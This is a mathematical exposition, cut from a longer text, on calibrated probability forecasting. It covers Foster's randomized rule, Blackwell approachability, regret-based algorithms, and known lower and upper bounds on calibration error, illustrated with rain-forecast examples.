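Hart finds it clear that the forecaster has a good reply to any strategy the forecaster knows, but calls it "a big surprise" that a single forecasting strategy works against all of them. The surprise comes from the minimax theorem, which is the only difficult part of the proof.

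The proof gives no practical way to find that strategy. With ten days and the forecasts 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, Nature can choose from 1,024 sequences of outcomes. Each of the forecaster's plans must specify a forecast after every possible history, so she has $11^{1023}$ plans to randomize over, a number with 1,066 digits. Approachability makes an explicit rule possible by breaking the problem into single rounds.

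### What to do in a single round

Blackwell's theorem also has a form that tells the player how to move. Let $a$ be the average payoff so far and $b$ the point of the target set closest to it. The player should choose her next move with odds $w$ such that

$$\sum_i w(i)\,\bigl(c(i,j)-b\bigr)\cdot(a-b)\le 0\qquad\text{for every } j.$$

The dot means multiplying matching entries of two vectors and adding the products. The plane through $b$ at right angles to the line from $a$ to $b$ separates the current average from the target set. The condition requires the next round's expected payoff to be on the plane or on the target's side of it, whatever the opponent does. Adding such a payoff tends to pull the average towards the target.

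Suitable odds exist because the condition concerns only the direction from $b$ to $a$. The payoff along that direction is a single number, so the minimax theorem applies. If the player knew her opponent's odds, she could put the expected payoff inside the target set, and so on the correct side of the plane. By the theorem, she therefore has odds that keep it on that side even when she doesn't know her opponent's. These odds change from round to round as the average moves. Repetition helps because the player has to correct only her current error in each round.

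For Foster's target, the closest point is easy to find. Replace every positive entry of $a$ with zero and leave the others alone. The difference $a-b$ then consists of the positive deficits and excesses, with zeros everywhere else. Writing $x^+$ for the larger of $x$ and 0, the condition becomes

$$\sum_{i=1}^m w(i)\left[d(i)^+\left(\frac{i-1}{m}-j\right)+e(i)^+\left(j-\frac im\right)\right]\le 0$$

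for both outcomes, $j=0$ and $j=1$. The point $b$ has dropped out because it has zeros wherever $a-b$ has positive entries, so their product is zero.

### The rule

Before each round, the forecaster calculates the deficits and excesses from her record and does one of two things.

1. If the frequency at some level lies in its interval, so that $d(i)\le0$ and $e(i)\le0$, she announces $M(i)$.
2. Otherwise, she finds two neighbouring levels with an excess at the lower one and a deficit at the upper one, so that $e(i-1)>0$ and $d(i)>0$. She draws her forecast at random, with probabilities

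$$P\bigl(M(i-1)\bigr)=\frac{d(i)}{d(i)+e(i-1)},\qquad P\bigl(M(i)\bigr)=\frac{e(i-1)}{d(i)+e(i-1)}.$$

If several levels qualify in step 1, or several pairs in step 2, she can use any of them.

Foster's paper prints step 2 with the announced levels shifted up by one, to $M(i)$ and $M(i+1)$. With $m=2$ this would call for a forecast of 1.25. The proof in the same paper uses $i-1$ and $i$, and Carvajal corrects the rule accordingly. (The published version of his correction had a misprint in the same formula, which he fixed in a later copy.)

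Step 2 always finds a pair. The deficit at level 1 can't be positive, because no frequency is below 0, and the excess at level $m$ can't be positive, because no frequency is above 1. So if every frequency is outside its interval, level 1 has an excess and level $m$ has a deficit. The lowest level with a deficit is therefore above level 1. The level just below it has no deficit, and its frequency is also outside its interval, so it has an excess.

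An unused level qualifies for step 1, since its deficit and excess are both zero. The forecaster therefore randomizes only after she has used every level at least once. Suppose the grid has $m=2$. She announces 0.25 on the first day, and it rains. The next day she announces 0.75, because that level is still unused, and it stays dry. Her score is now 0.75, the worst possible on this grid. The excess at the lower level and the deficit at the upper level are both 0.25, so on the third day she tosses a fair coin to choose between the two levels.

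For the 100-day record on the grid with $m=5$, step 1 applies. The frequencies at 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9 are all in their intervals, so on day 101 the forecaster may announce any of these three numbers. She could announce a 10% or a 90% chance of rain without checking the weather. According to Carvajal, a forecaster who follows the rule learns nothing about the future from the past and only tries to make up for her earlier inaccuracies.

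Step 2 is less erratic, because the two possible forecasts are only $1/m$ apart. Foster counts this as one of the rule's two virtues, since the randomization "only hides the last digit of the forecast". With $m=100$, the forecaster might randomize between 30.5% and 31.5%. That small uncertainty is enough to protect her from an adversary who knows the odds of each.

### Why neighbouring levels balance

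It has rained too often on days given the lower forecast of the pair and too seldom on days given the upper one. If the next day is dry, the lower forecast improves the record and the upper one makes it worse. If it rains, the reverse is true.

The two effects are the same size because the lower interval ends where the upper one begins. On the grid with $m=5$, for example, the intervals around 0.3 and 0.5 meet at 0.4. If it rains, a forecast of 0.3 adds $1-0.4=0.6$ to the total excess at 0.3, while a forecast of 0.5 subtracts 0.6 from the total deficit at 0.5. If it stays dry, a forecast of 0.3 subtracts 0.4 from the excess, while a forecast of 0.5 adds 0.4 to the deficit.

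In Blackwell's condition, only $e(i-1)$ and $d(i)$ matter. A level can't have both a deficit and an excess, so $d(i-1)$ and $e(i)$ are negative and their positive parts are zero. The left-hand side is therefore

$$w(i-1)\,e(i-1)\left(j-\frac{i-1}{m}\right)+w(i)\,d(i)\left(\frac{i-1}{m}-j\right),$$

which equals

$$\left(j-\frac{i-1}{m}\right)\bigl[w(i-1)\,e(i-1)-w(i)\,d(i)\bigr].$$

With the rule's probabilities, both products in the square brackets are $d(i)\,e(i-1)/(d(i)+e(i-1))$, so the bracket is zero and the condition holds with equality for both outcomes. It also holds with equality in step 1, because both positive parts are zero at the level the forecaster announces.

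The two levels must be neighbours. Suppose the forecaster instead combined an excess at 0.1, whose interval ends at 0.2, with a deficit at 0.5, whose interval starts at 0.4, and chose the odds so that the probability times the error was the same number $\kappa$ at both levels. The left-hand side of the condition would be $\kappa(1-0.2)+\kappa(0.4-1)=0.2\kappa$ if it rained and $\kappa(0-0.2)+\kappa(0.4-0)=0.2\kappa$ if it stayed dry, so the errors would tend to grow in either case.

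### One round in numbers

The 20-round record with $m=2$ has an excess of 0.10 at the lower level and a deficit of 0.05 at the upper level. Neither frequency is in its interval, so the forecaster randomizes. She announces 0.25 with probability $0.05/0.15=1/3$ and 0.75 with probability $2/3$.

She is less likely to use the level with the larger error because a further mistake there would do the most harm, even though that level most needs correction. The probabilities offset the difference in error, since $\frac13\times0.10=\frac23\times0.05$.

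If it rains, the left-hand side of Blackwell's condition is

$$\tfrac13\times0.10\times0.5+\tfrac23\times0.05\times(-0.5)=0.$$

If it stays dry, both signs change and the result is zero again.

Running totals show what this zero achieves. Multiplied by 20 rounds, the excess is 2 and the deficit is 1. In other words, it rained on 2 days too many at the lower level for the frequency to be in the interval, and on 1 day too few at the upper level. The squares of these totals add up to $4+1=5$. The next round changes one of the totals by half a day:

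| Forecast drawn | Probability | Sum of squares if it rains | Sum of squares if dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1/3 | $2.5^2+1^2=7.25$ | $1.5^2+1^2=3.25$ |
| 0.75 | 2/3 | $2^2+0.5^2=4.25$ | $2^2+1.5^2=6.25$ |
| Expected value | | 5.25 | 5.25 |

The adversary gains nothing from choosing one outcome over the other. The expected change in the sum of squares is a first-order part, proportional to the size of the step, plus the square of the step. The first-order part is zero for either outcome, as Blackwell's condition requires, so the expected change is $0.5^2=0.25$.

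The sum has gone up, but calibration depends on averages, and squared averages have $T^2$ in the denominator. Before the round, the squares of the average excess and deficit added up to $5/20^2=0.0125$. Afterwards the expected value is $5.25/21^2\approx0.0119$, so on average the record moves slightly closer to the target.

If the forecaster flipped a fair coin instead, the adversary would choose rain. The expected sum of squares would then rise to 5.75, or about 0.0130 after dividing by $21^2$, and the record would move further from the target.

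### Why the errors die out

The same calculation proves the theorem for every grid. Let $\Phi_T$ be the sum of the squares of all positive total deficits and excesses after $T$ rounds. If $x$ is one of these totals and the next round changes it by $\delta$, then

$$\bigl((x+\delta)^+\bigr)^2\le (x^+)^2+2x^+\delta+\delta^2.$$

The terms $2x^+\delta$ are the first-order change. Added up over all the totals and averaged over the forecaster's random draw, they come to zero for either outcome, because the rule satisfies Blackwell's condition with equality. As for the terms $\delta^2$, a round changes only the two totals of the announced level, each by at most 1. So the expected value of $\Phi$ rises by at most 2 per round, and after $T$ rounds it is at most $2T$. Dividing by $T^2$ gives

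$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^m\left(d(i)^+\right)^2+\left(e(i)^+\right)^2\right]\le\frac2T.$$

The right-hand side tends to zero, so the positive deficits and excesses must too. Because the number of levels is fixed, their sum also tends to zero. The calibration score is at most $1/(2m)$ plus this sum, so any excess over $1/(2m)$ tends to zero.

On the grid with $m=2$, the squares of the steps that matter are only 0.25, so the bound improves to $1/(4T)$. After 1,000 rounds, the expected score is at most about 0.27 against any adversary, of which 0.25 is slack. This guarantee has little practical use, and a more useful one needs a finer grid and therefore more rounds.

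The proof doesn't use a probability of rain, because its inequality holds separately for a rainy day and a dry day. The adversary can therefore choose between them in any way that doesn't depend on the current draw. The only randomness is in the forecaster's draws. Because she could have an unlucky run, the guarantee is about expected values or high probabilities. In Carvajal's formulation, for every $\varepsilon>0$ there is a date, the same for all sequences of outcomes, such that the sum of the positive deficits and excesses has probability less than $\varepsilon$ of reaching $\varepsilon$ at any time after that date.

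### Earlier and later proofs

Foster and Vohra had already shown that calibration is possible before Foster's 1999 proof, in a 1991 technical report that became their 1998 paper. According to Foster, the 1999 rule is almost identical to the first algorithm they devised in 1991, but the original proof was "very long". Other proofs followed, and in his abstract he asks whether the literature needs one more. He answers "Probably not", but offers the new proof because it is short and its randomization is mild. In a footnote he thanks Hart for supplying the proof of the paper's only result.

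Mannor and Stoltz quote that question at the start of their paper and add another proof, which starts from Blackwell's theorem instead of from a plausible rule. Their argument is shorter and more general, but the forecaster it produces has to solve an optimization problem before every forecast. They describe Foster's algorithm as a clever modification of their general method for yes/no events, and say its advantage is that it can be stated explicitly.

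Carvajal simplifies Foster's proof by replacing Blackwell's theorem with a more specialized one from *Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (Greenwald, Jafari and Marks, 2006). The specialized theorem covers only the negative orthant, which is the target Foster needs. The proof then no longer has to find a closest point. It only has to multiply the positive parts of the running totals by the expected payoff of the next round and check the sign of the result. Carvajal shows that for the corrected rule the result is exactly zero whenever the forecaster randomizes.

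Under the theorem of Greenwald and colleagues, the quantity that Blackwell requires to be at most zero need only stay below some constant. For example, if the first-order change in the running totals were at most 10 per round instead of zero, the sum of squares $\Phi_T$ would grow to at most $12T$ instead of $2T$, and dividing by $T^2$ would still bring it to zero.

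## How much computation and how many rounds calibration takes

A forecaster who wants to be calibrated has to do a little arithmetic before each forecast and keep forecasting for enough rounds that her errors average out. The number of rounds is the larger burden, and mathematicians still don't know how small it can be.

### A weight for every forecast

Abernethy and colleagues followed their existence proof with an algorithm. The permitted forecasts are $0, 1/m, 2/m, \ldots, 1$, so the spacing is $\varepsilon=1/m$. For each forecast $i/m$, the forecaster keeps a weight $\theta(i)$ that starts at zero and stays between −1 and 1. Roughly, the weight is positive if it has rained too often after that forecast and negative if it has rained too seldom.

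Before each round she goes through three cases.

1. If $\theta(0)\le0$, she announces 0.
2. Otherwise, if $\theta(m)\ge0$, she announces 1.
3. Otherwise, the first weight is positive and the last is negative, so somewhere a positive weight $\theta(i)$ has a neighbour $\theta(i+1)$ that is zero or negative. She finds such a pair and draws her forecast at random, with probabilities

$$w(i)=\frac{|\theta(i+1)|}{\theta(i)+|\theta(i+1)|},\qquad w(i+1)=\frac{\theta(i)}{\theta(i)+|\theta(i+1)|}.$$

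She can find the pair by binary search. She checks the middle weight, keeps the half of the list that starts positive and ends at zero or below, and repeats. With $m=100$ this takes at most seven checks.

Suppose $m=5$ and the weights for 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 are 0.3, 0.5, 0.2, −0.4, 0.1 and −0.6. The search looks at 0.4, where the weight is positive, and then at 0.6, where it is negative. The forecaster therefore announces 0.4 with probability 2/3 and 0.6 with probability 1/3. (The weights also change sign between 0.8 and 1, but one pair is enough.)

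After the outcome $y$, she calculates a payoff for each of the two forecasts she might have announced,

$$\ell(i)=w(i)\left(y-\frac im\right),$$

and adds a small multiple $\eta$ of it to the corresponding weight. If a weight leaves the range from −1 to 1, she moves it back to the nearest end. In the example, rain gives payoffs of $\frac23\times0.6=0.4$ and $\frac13\times0.4\approx0.13$. With $\eta=0.05$, the weight at 0.4 rises from 0.2 to 0.22 and the weight at 0.6 rises from −0.4 to about −0.393. All the other weights stay the same, so the update takes a fixed amount of time on any grid. The search takes time proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

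### How regret bounds the score

The guarantee comes from the theory of regret. Suppose that somebody chooses a point $x_t$ from a fixed set in each round, then learns a list of costs $f_t$ and pays $f_t\cdot x_t$. Her regret is the difference between what she paid and what the best single choice would have cost in hindsight:

$$\mathrm{Regret}_T=\sum_{t=1}^T f_t\cdot x_t-\min_x\sum_{t=1}^T f_t\cdot x.$$

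A commuter who spent 50 hours in traffic last year, but would have spent only 45 by taking the coast road every day, has a regret of 5 hours. Some learning algorithms keep regret over $T$ rounds to order $\sqrt T$ whatever the losses are, so the average regret per round tends to zero.

In the calibration algorithm, the chosen point is the list of weights and the cost is $-\ell_t\cdot\theta_t$. In other words, the weights earn $\ell_t\cdot\theta_t$ in each round. In hindsight, the best fixed weights are 1 wherever the payoffs add up to a positive number and −1 wherever they add up to a negative one. They would have earned

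$$\sum_{i=0}^m\left|\sum_{t=1}^T\ell_t(i)\right|,$$

which is the cumulative calibration error, except that it uses the forecaster's odds instead of her actual draws. For the 100-day record, with each forecast treated as certain, the best weights are 1 at the 0.3 level and −1 at the 0.5 level. They earn $6+3=9$.

The forecaster's odds ensure that the weights she actually uses earn very little. In the third case their earnings are

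$$\ell_t\cdot\theta_t=\frac{\theta(i)\,|\theta(i+1)|}{\theta(i)+|\theta(i+1)|}\cdot\frac1m\le\frac\varepsilon2,$$

whether or not it rains. The inequality holds because neither weight is larger than 1 in size. In the first two cases the earnings are zero or negative. Over $T$ rounds the weights therefore earn at most $T\varepsilon/2$, and the best fixed weights earn exactly the regret more than that total. Dividing by $T$ gives

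$$\text{score}-\frac\varepsilon2\le\frac{\mathrm{Regret}_T}{T}.$$

The term $\varepsilon/2$ is the discretization slack, so any low-regret method of choosing weights will bring the score down to $\varepsilon/2$ or lower.

### Which way the weights move

Somebody who programs the algorithm from the preprint will find a sign error. The reduction defines the cost as $f=-\ell$, and gradient descent subtracts a multiple of the cost, so the correct step is

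$$\theta-\eta f=\theta+\eta\,\ell.$$

The preprint's listing has $\theta-\eta\,\ell$.

The sign error can give the forecaster the worst possible score. Suppose it rains every day. All the weights start at zero, so she announces 0 on the first day, and the payoff at that forecast is 1. With the printed sign, $\theta(0)$ becomes negative, so she announces 0 every day after that and her score is 1. With the correct sign, $\theta(0)$ becomes positive while $\theta(m)$ is still zero, so she announces 1 from the second day on.

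### What the gradient step guarantees

The update is online gradient descent, a method due to Martin Zinkevich, and a short calculation bounds its regret. Let $\theta^*$ be the best fixed weights. Each payoff list has length at most 1, and moving a weight back into its range can't take it further from $\theta^*$, so

$$\|\theta_{t+1}-\theta^*\|^2\le\|\theta_t-\theta^*\|^2-2\eta\,\ell_t\cdot(\theta^*-\theta_t)+\eta^2.$$

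The squared distance on the left starts at no more than $m+1$ and can't fall below zero. Adding up the rounds therefore gives

$$\mathrm{Regret}_T\le\frac{m+1}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta T}2.$$

The best step size is $\eta=\sqrt{(m+1)/T}$, which makes the regret at most $\sqrt{(m+1)T}$. The score then exceeds the slack by at most $\sqrt{(m+1)/T}$, or $O(1/\sqrt{\varepsilon T})$ in the notation of Abernethy and colleagues.

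Their listing gives the step size only as $O(T^{-1/2})$, which is fine for a fixed grid but omits the dependence on $m$. With $m=100$ and a million rounds, the guaranteed upper bound on the excess is about 0.01 for a step of 0.01, but 0.051 for a step of exactly $T^{-1/2}=0.001$.

The random draws add an error of the same order. The forecaster can avoid this error by updating only the weight of the forecast she announced, with payoff $y-i/m$. The calculation above then bounds her expected score directly.

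### Binary search in Foster's rule

Foster's 1999 rule can be as fast as the algorithm of Abernethy and colleagues, although they call theirs the first efficient algorithm for calibrated forecasting. They say every earlier algorithm needed time polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, compared with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for theirs.

A forecaster who follows Foster's rule can use binary search instead of scanning all $m$ levels for one whose frequency is in its interval. She checks the middle level and announces it if its frequency is in its interval. Otherwise she continues in the upper half if the level has an excess and in the lower half if it has a deficit. The lowest level never has a deficit and the highest never has an excess, so the search must end either at a level she can announce or at two neighbouring levels, the lower with an excess and the upper with a deficit.

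For the 100-day record, she might check 0.5 and find a deficit, then check 0.3 and find an excess. She would then announce 0.3 with probability 1/4 and 0.5 with probability 3/4. Under a literal reading of the rule, she would announce 0.1, 0.7 or 0.9, which her search never reached, but the pair she found also satisfies Blackwell's condition.

Foster's rule needs about as many rounds as the gradient algorithm. The expected sum of the squares of the positive deficits and excesses is at most $2/T$, and each level has at most one positive deficit or excess. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expected sum of these positive values is at most $\sqrt{2m/T}$, which is within a constant factor of the bound for the gradient algorithm.

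The factor $\sqrt m$ comes from how the score adds up errors. Perchet (2018), in *Approachability, Regret and Calibration implications and equivalences*, gives a general bound for Blackwell's strategy. After $T$ rounds, the expected straight-line distance to the target is at most $2\sqrt{\kappa/T}$, where $\kappa$ is the largest squared length of a single payoff. The number of levels doesn't appear in this bound until we convert the straight-line distance into a sum of absolute errors.

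So the claim to be first is doubtful, and a computer can easily run even the naive scan on a grid of 100 levels. The more important result in the paper by Abernethy and colleagues is the general one in its title, that any low-regret algorithm for linear costs can be converted into a strategy for approachability, and vice versa.

### How fine to make the grid

A finer grid has less slack but takes longer to fill with data. For a million rounds, the gradient algorithm gives the following guarantees, with $m+1$ rounded to $m$:

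| $m$ | Slack $\frac{1}{2m}$ | Excess $\sqrt{m/T}$ | Bound on the score | Bound on the cumulative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.053 | 53,000 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.017 | 17,000 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 15,000 |
| 200 | 0.0025 | 0.014 | 0.017 | 17,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 32,000 |

The best choice is $m=100$, the cube root of a million. In general, the sum

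$$\frac\varepsilon2+\frac1{\sqrt{\varepsilon T}}$$

is smallest at $\varepsilon=T^{-1/3}$, where it equals $1.5\,T^{-1/3}$. Multiplying by $T$ gives a cumulative error of $1.5\,T^{2/3}$. Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound*, describes the same trade-off in cumulative terms, as a balance between $\sqrt{mT}$ and $T/m$.

This is slow, since a million rounds take more than 2,700 years at one forecast a day. Over 1,000 days, the best grid has $m=10$ and the guarantee is only 0.15. The guarantee covers the worst possible adversary, so a forecaster of real weather can expect to do better.

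Papers that keep the grid fixed usually report a rate of $1/\sqrt T$, which is faster than $T^{-1/3}$ because it describes only the excess over the slack. With $m=10$, that excess falls from 0.003 after a million rounds to 0.0003 after a hundred million, but the slack stays at 0.05. The rate $T^{-1/3}$ describes how quickly the whole score can approach zero if the forecaster chooses a finer grid for a longer record.

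### Why the lower bound is hard to raise

Some error is unavoidable. If the adversary tosses a fair coin in every round, the best forecast is always 0.5, and luck alone produces a cumulative error of order $\sqrt T$. In a million rounds the expected error is about 400. For two decades $\sqrt T$ was the best known lower bound, while the best known upper bound was of order $T^{2/3}$.

An obvious way to try to close the gap is to divide a million rounds into 100 periods of 10,000, with a 1% chance of rain in the first period, 2% in the second and so on up to 100%. A truthful forecaster announces the actual chance in each period. Random variation produces an error in every period, and the errors add up to about 3,100, which is of order $T^{2/3}$.

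But Qiao and Valiant (2020), in *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping*, point out that the forecaster doesn't have to be truthful. If she announces the average chance over the whole record, 50.5%, in every round, her expected error is only about 330. She is then almost ten times better calibrated than if she were truthful, even though her forecasts are useless in nearly every period.

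A forecaster can also repair old errors. Suppose the adversary uses a fair coin to decide whether it rains in each of 1,000 rounds, then makes it rain for 1,000 rounds and keeps it dry for 1,000. The forecaster says 0.5 during the tosses, and it rains in 480 of those rounds instead of 500. She knows the next rounds will be wet, but she still says 0.5 for 40 of them, which brings the 0.5 level to 520 rainy rounds out of 1,040, exactly half. If she then says 1 for the remaining wet rounds and 0 for the dry ones, her final score is zero. If there had been too much rain during the tosses, she could have used the dry rounds in the same way.

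Qiao and Valiant give the adversary two countermeasures, the first of which is early stopping. After 250,000 rounds, the forecasts of the forecaster who always says 50.5% imply 126,250 rainy rounds, but only about 32,500 have occurred. If the adversary then abandons its plan and keeps every remaining round dry, this shortfall can never shrink. When a record contains both shortfalls and excesses of rain, the adversary preserves whichever kind of error is larger, so it can make at least half of the error at any moment permanent.

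The other countermeasure, sidestepping, keeps the forecaster from repairing past errors. If it has rained too often after forecasts of 0.5, the adversary raises the chance of rain to 75%, so forecasting 0.5 again would tend to increase the surplus of rain. After that period, the adversary moves the chance to 62.5% or 87.5%, depending on the direction of the latest error.

This can't go on for long, because each move halves the remaining range. After about 20 moves the range is narrower than one millionth, and in a record of a million rounds the forecaster can then use a single forecast from then on with almost no added calibration error. Protecting every error in this way raises the lower bound only to about $\sqrt{T\log T}$. To raise it further, the adversary has to let the forecaster repair some errors to preserve many others.

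### The sign-preservation game

Qiao and Valiant invented a board game to find out how many errors can be preserved. The board is a row of cells that represent chances of rain, from low to high. One player, the pointer, acts as the adversary and picks an empty cell, which sets the chance of rain for the next period. The other, the labeler, then puts a sign in that cell. A plus means that it rained more often than forecast when forecasts were near that chance, and a minus means that it rained less often.

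A plus disappears if the pointer later picks a cell to its left, because a lower chance of rain lets the forecaster cancel the surplus. A minus disappears if the pointer later picks a cell to its right. The pointer wants as many signs as possible to remain at the end, and may stop the game early.

On a board with three cells and two rounds, the pointer starts in the middle. If the labeler puts a plus there, the pointer next picks the right-hand cell, and if the labeler puts a minus, the left-hand cell. Neither move removes the first sign, so both signs remain. Filling the last cell in a third round would be a mistake. For example, if the middle and right-hand cells both hold pluses, a move to the left-hand cell would remove them both.

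The same strategy keeps three signs in three rounds on seven cells, and eight signs in eight rounds on 255 cells. The number of signs grows only with the logarithm of the number of cells, which was also the problem with sidestepping. Qiao and Valiant improved on this by proving that a result for one board carries over to much larger ones. Since eight signs survive on 255 cells, more than 20 can survive 64 rounds on a board of $255^2=65{,}025$ cells. They repeated this step and translated surviving signs back into calibration errors to prove a lower bound of order $T^{0.528}$.

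Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, raised the lower bound to order $T^{0.54389}$. Their adversary is also weaker, because it doesn't use the forecasts and so could fix all the outcomes in advance.

### Below $T^{2/3}$

Dagan and colleagues also used the game to build a better forecaster. They changed two rules so that the pointer may pick a cell again once its sign is gone, and the labeler may choose which of the removable signs to remove. They then proved that a good strategy for the labeler gives a good strategy for the forecaster.

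To see why, suppose the forecaster knows the chance of rain before each round and rounds it to the nearest of 100 levels. Over a million rounds, her error comes partly from rounding, which adds at most 5,000, and partly from luck, which adds up over the levels and can be similarly large. Using fewer levels would reduce the error from luck but increase the rounding error. Dagan and colleagues reduce the error from luck by using fewer different forecasts, and they control the rounding error by choosing its direction. The forecaster rounds down if the labeler's sign is a plus and up if it is a minus. When the chance of rain later moves to the side on which an error can be repaired, she repeats the old forecast to cancel the error, so only the errors whose signs stay on the board accumulate.

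The labeler exploits an imbalance that the pointer can't avoid. A move in the right half of the board removes all the minuses in the left half, so the labeler can then place more minuses than before, which leaves fewer pluses. By repeating this on smaller and smaller parts of a board with $n$ cells, the labeler keeps the number of signs that survive after $n$ rounds to order $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ for some small $\varepsilon>0$ (here a constant unrelated to the grid). The forecaster's cumulative error is then of order $T^{2/3-\varepsilon/18}$. This was the first improvement on $T^{2/3}$, though Dagan and colleagues didn't calculate $\varepsilon$.

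A real forecaster doesn't know the chance of rain. Dagan and colleagues use the minimax theorem to remove the assumption that the forecaster does, so their proof, like Hart's, gives no practical way to find the strategy. In July 2026, Zhang gave an explicit algorithm. It feeds an estimate of the chance of rain into Dagan and colleagues' procedure and uses a Blackwell-style correction to control the difference between the estimates and the outcomes.

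Zhang's algorithm runs in polynomial time, taking on the order of $T^{7/2}\log T$ steps in total over $T$ rounds. For a million rounds, that is about $2\times10^{22}$ steps, ignoring constants, which would take a computer performing a trillion steps a second more than 600 years. The binary searches in the gradient algorithm take about seven million steps in total for the same number of rounds.

In October 2026, *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* gave the first explicit exponent below 2/3, proving an upper bound of order $T^{0.662942288}$. Its proof uses a simpler strategy for the labeler and a more efficient translation from the game to the forecasts. Like the proof by Dagan and colleagues, it relies on the minimax theorem.

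The improvement is tiny at any realistic length. Ignoring constants, it lowers the bound for a million rounds from 10,000 to about 9,500, or 5%. The new bound would be half the old one only after about $10^{81}$ rounds. One constant in the proof is also larger than $10^{20}$. The cumulative error after a million rounds can't exceed a million, so the theorem as proved gives no useful bound at that length. (The constant comes from a crude treatment of short games, and a more careful proof might reduce it a lot.) A computer search over the strategy's parameters found an exponent smaller by only about six billionths, so a substantial improvement will probably need a different strategy or a different analysis.

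The known bounds on the cumulative error compare as follows:

| Bound | Source | Order | At a million rounds, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Fair coin | $T^{1/2}$ | 1,000 |
| Lower | Qiao and Valiant | $T^{0.528}$ | 1,470 |
| Lower | Dagan and colleagues | $T^{0.54389}$ | 1,830 |
| Upper | *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* | $T^{0.662942288}$ | 9,500 |
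| Upper | Grid of about $T^{1/3}$ levels | $T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 |

The true exponent lies between 0.54389 and 0.662942288. For smooth calibration error, the best possible order is known to be exactly $\sqrt T$, as Ji and Gu (2026) proved in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*.

### When the chance of rain hardly changes

All these upper bounds allow for an adversary who chooses the worst possible outcome in every round. If the chance of rain is always the same, a much simpler method works. The forecaster divides the record into stretches, each twice as long as the one before, and throughout a stretch she announces the frequency of rain in all the earlier ones. She makes only about 20 different forecasts in a million rounds, and her cumulative error is of order $\sqrt T$, apart from logarithmic factors. But the method fails completely if the outcomes are arbitrary.

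Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026), in *Adaptive Calibration in Non-Stationary Environments*, combine the advantages of both approaches. They measure how far the chances of rain are from being constant in two ways. $C$ is the sum, over all rounds, of the distance between that round's chance and the median chance. $W$ is the number of stretches within which the chance stays the same. Up to logarithmic factors, their cumulative error is at most

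$$\min\left\{\sqrt T+(TC)^{1/3},\ \sqrt{WT}\right\}.$$

If the chance never changes, then $C=0$ and $W=1$, and both expressions equal $\sqrt T$. If the chances vary as much as possible, $C$ is proportional to $T$ and the bound is again of order $T^{2/3}$.

Both measures are useful. Suppose that over a million rounds the chance of rain stays within 0.001 of 30% but is slightly different every time. Then $C$ is at most 1,000 and the first expression is at most 2,000, while the second is a million, which makes it useless. If instead the chance is 20% for the first half of the record and 80% for the second, $C$ is 300,000 and the first expression is about 7,700, but $W$ is only 2 and the second expression is about 1,400.

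The forecaster doesn't need to know $C$ or $W$ in advance. The algorithm starts with a guess, tests whether the outcomes are consistent with it, and restarts with a larger guess if they aren't. The restarts add only another logarithmic factor. Liu and colleagues report that Huang and co-workers independently reached the bound in terms of $W$ at about the same time.

Stable chances reduce the squared score even more. Against an arbitrary adversary, several algorithms keep the total of the squared gaps, weighted by the number of rounds at each level, to order $T^{1/3}$, or about 100 in a million rounds. Liu and colleagues show that when the chance of rain is constant, a forecaster can keep this total to order $(\log T)^2$, but no forecaster can keep it below order $\log T$.

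## Why the forecasts must be randomized, and smoother definitions that avoid it

Foster's rule sometimes requires the forecaster to choose at random between two neighbouring levels. Some randomization is necessary, because a forecaster who never randomizes can't guarantee a calibration score below one half.

### Rain whenever the forecast is below 50%

A forecasting method is deterministic if the record so far fully determines the next forecast. An adversary who knows the method can then work out that forecast. If the adversary chooses rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%, the frequency of rain is 1 at every level below 0.5 and 0 at every other level. The gap between forecast and frequency is then at least 0.5 at every level, and so is the calibration score, which is the average gap. No deterministic method can therefore guarantee a lower score than forecasting 50% every day, which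 never scores above 0.5.

The argument comes from Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, and from a comment that Dawid published with it. In 1982 Dawid had thought it doubtful, but not impossible, that a coherent forecaster could be calibrated for every sequence of outcomes. Oakes proved that this is impossible. In his version, the chance of rain depends on the forecast $x$:

$$f(x)=\begin{cases}x+\tfrac12 & \text{if } x\le\tfrac12,\\[2pt] 1-x & \text{if } x>\tfrac12.\end{cases}$$

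The chance of rain is 80% after a forecast of 30%, and 30% after a forecast of 70%. The chance never equals the forecast, so the forecaster can't be calibrated. But the gap can be small, as when the forecast is 51% and the chance is 49%. Under the all-or-nothing rule, which Gupta and Ramdas credit to both Oakes and Dawid, the gap is always at least 50 percentage points.

Both rules need the jump at 50%. If Oakes had set the chance of rain to $1-x$ for every forecast $x$, the forecaster could have said 50% every day and been right. More generally, if the chance of rain changes continuously with the forecast, some forecast equals the chance of rain it produces.

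### What the random draw hides

Suppose a forecaster on Foster's grid with $m=10$ tosses a fair coin each day to choose between 0.45 and 0.55. An adversary who knows the odds but not the result has to choose the same outcome whichever forecast the coin selects. If it rains on half of the days, the frequency at each level will be about 0.5 and the score about 0.05, which is no more than the slack.

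An adversary who sees the result of the coin flip before choosing the weather can choose rain after every forecast of 0.45 and dry weather after every forecast of 0.55. The frequencies of rain are then 1 and 0, so the score is 0.55. Randomizing in rock-paper-scissors fails in the same way if your opponent sees your hand before choosing.

Besides keeping the random draw hidden, the forecaster has to adjust the forecast levels and their odds to the record of past forecasts and outcomes, as in Foster's rule.

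In *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2018), Foster and Hart call forecasts "leaky" if they become known before the outcome is settled. Many events, unlike rain, depend on the forecast. For example, a minister who reads that she has a 45% chance of resigning can still decide either way.

### A simpler procedure on the grid

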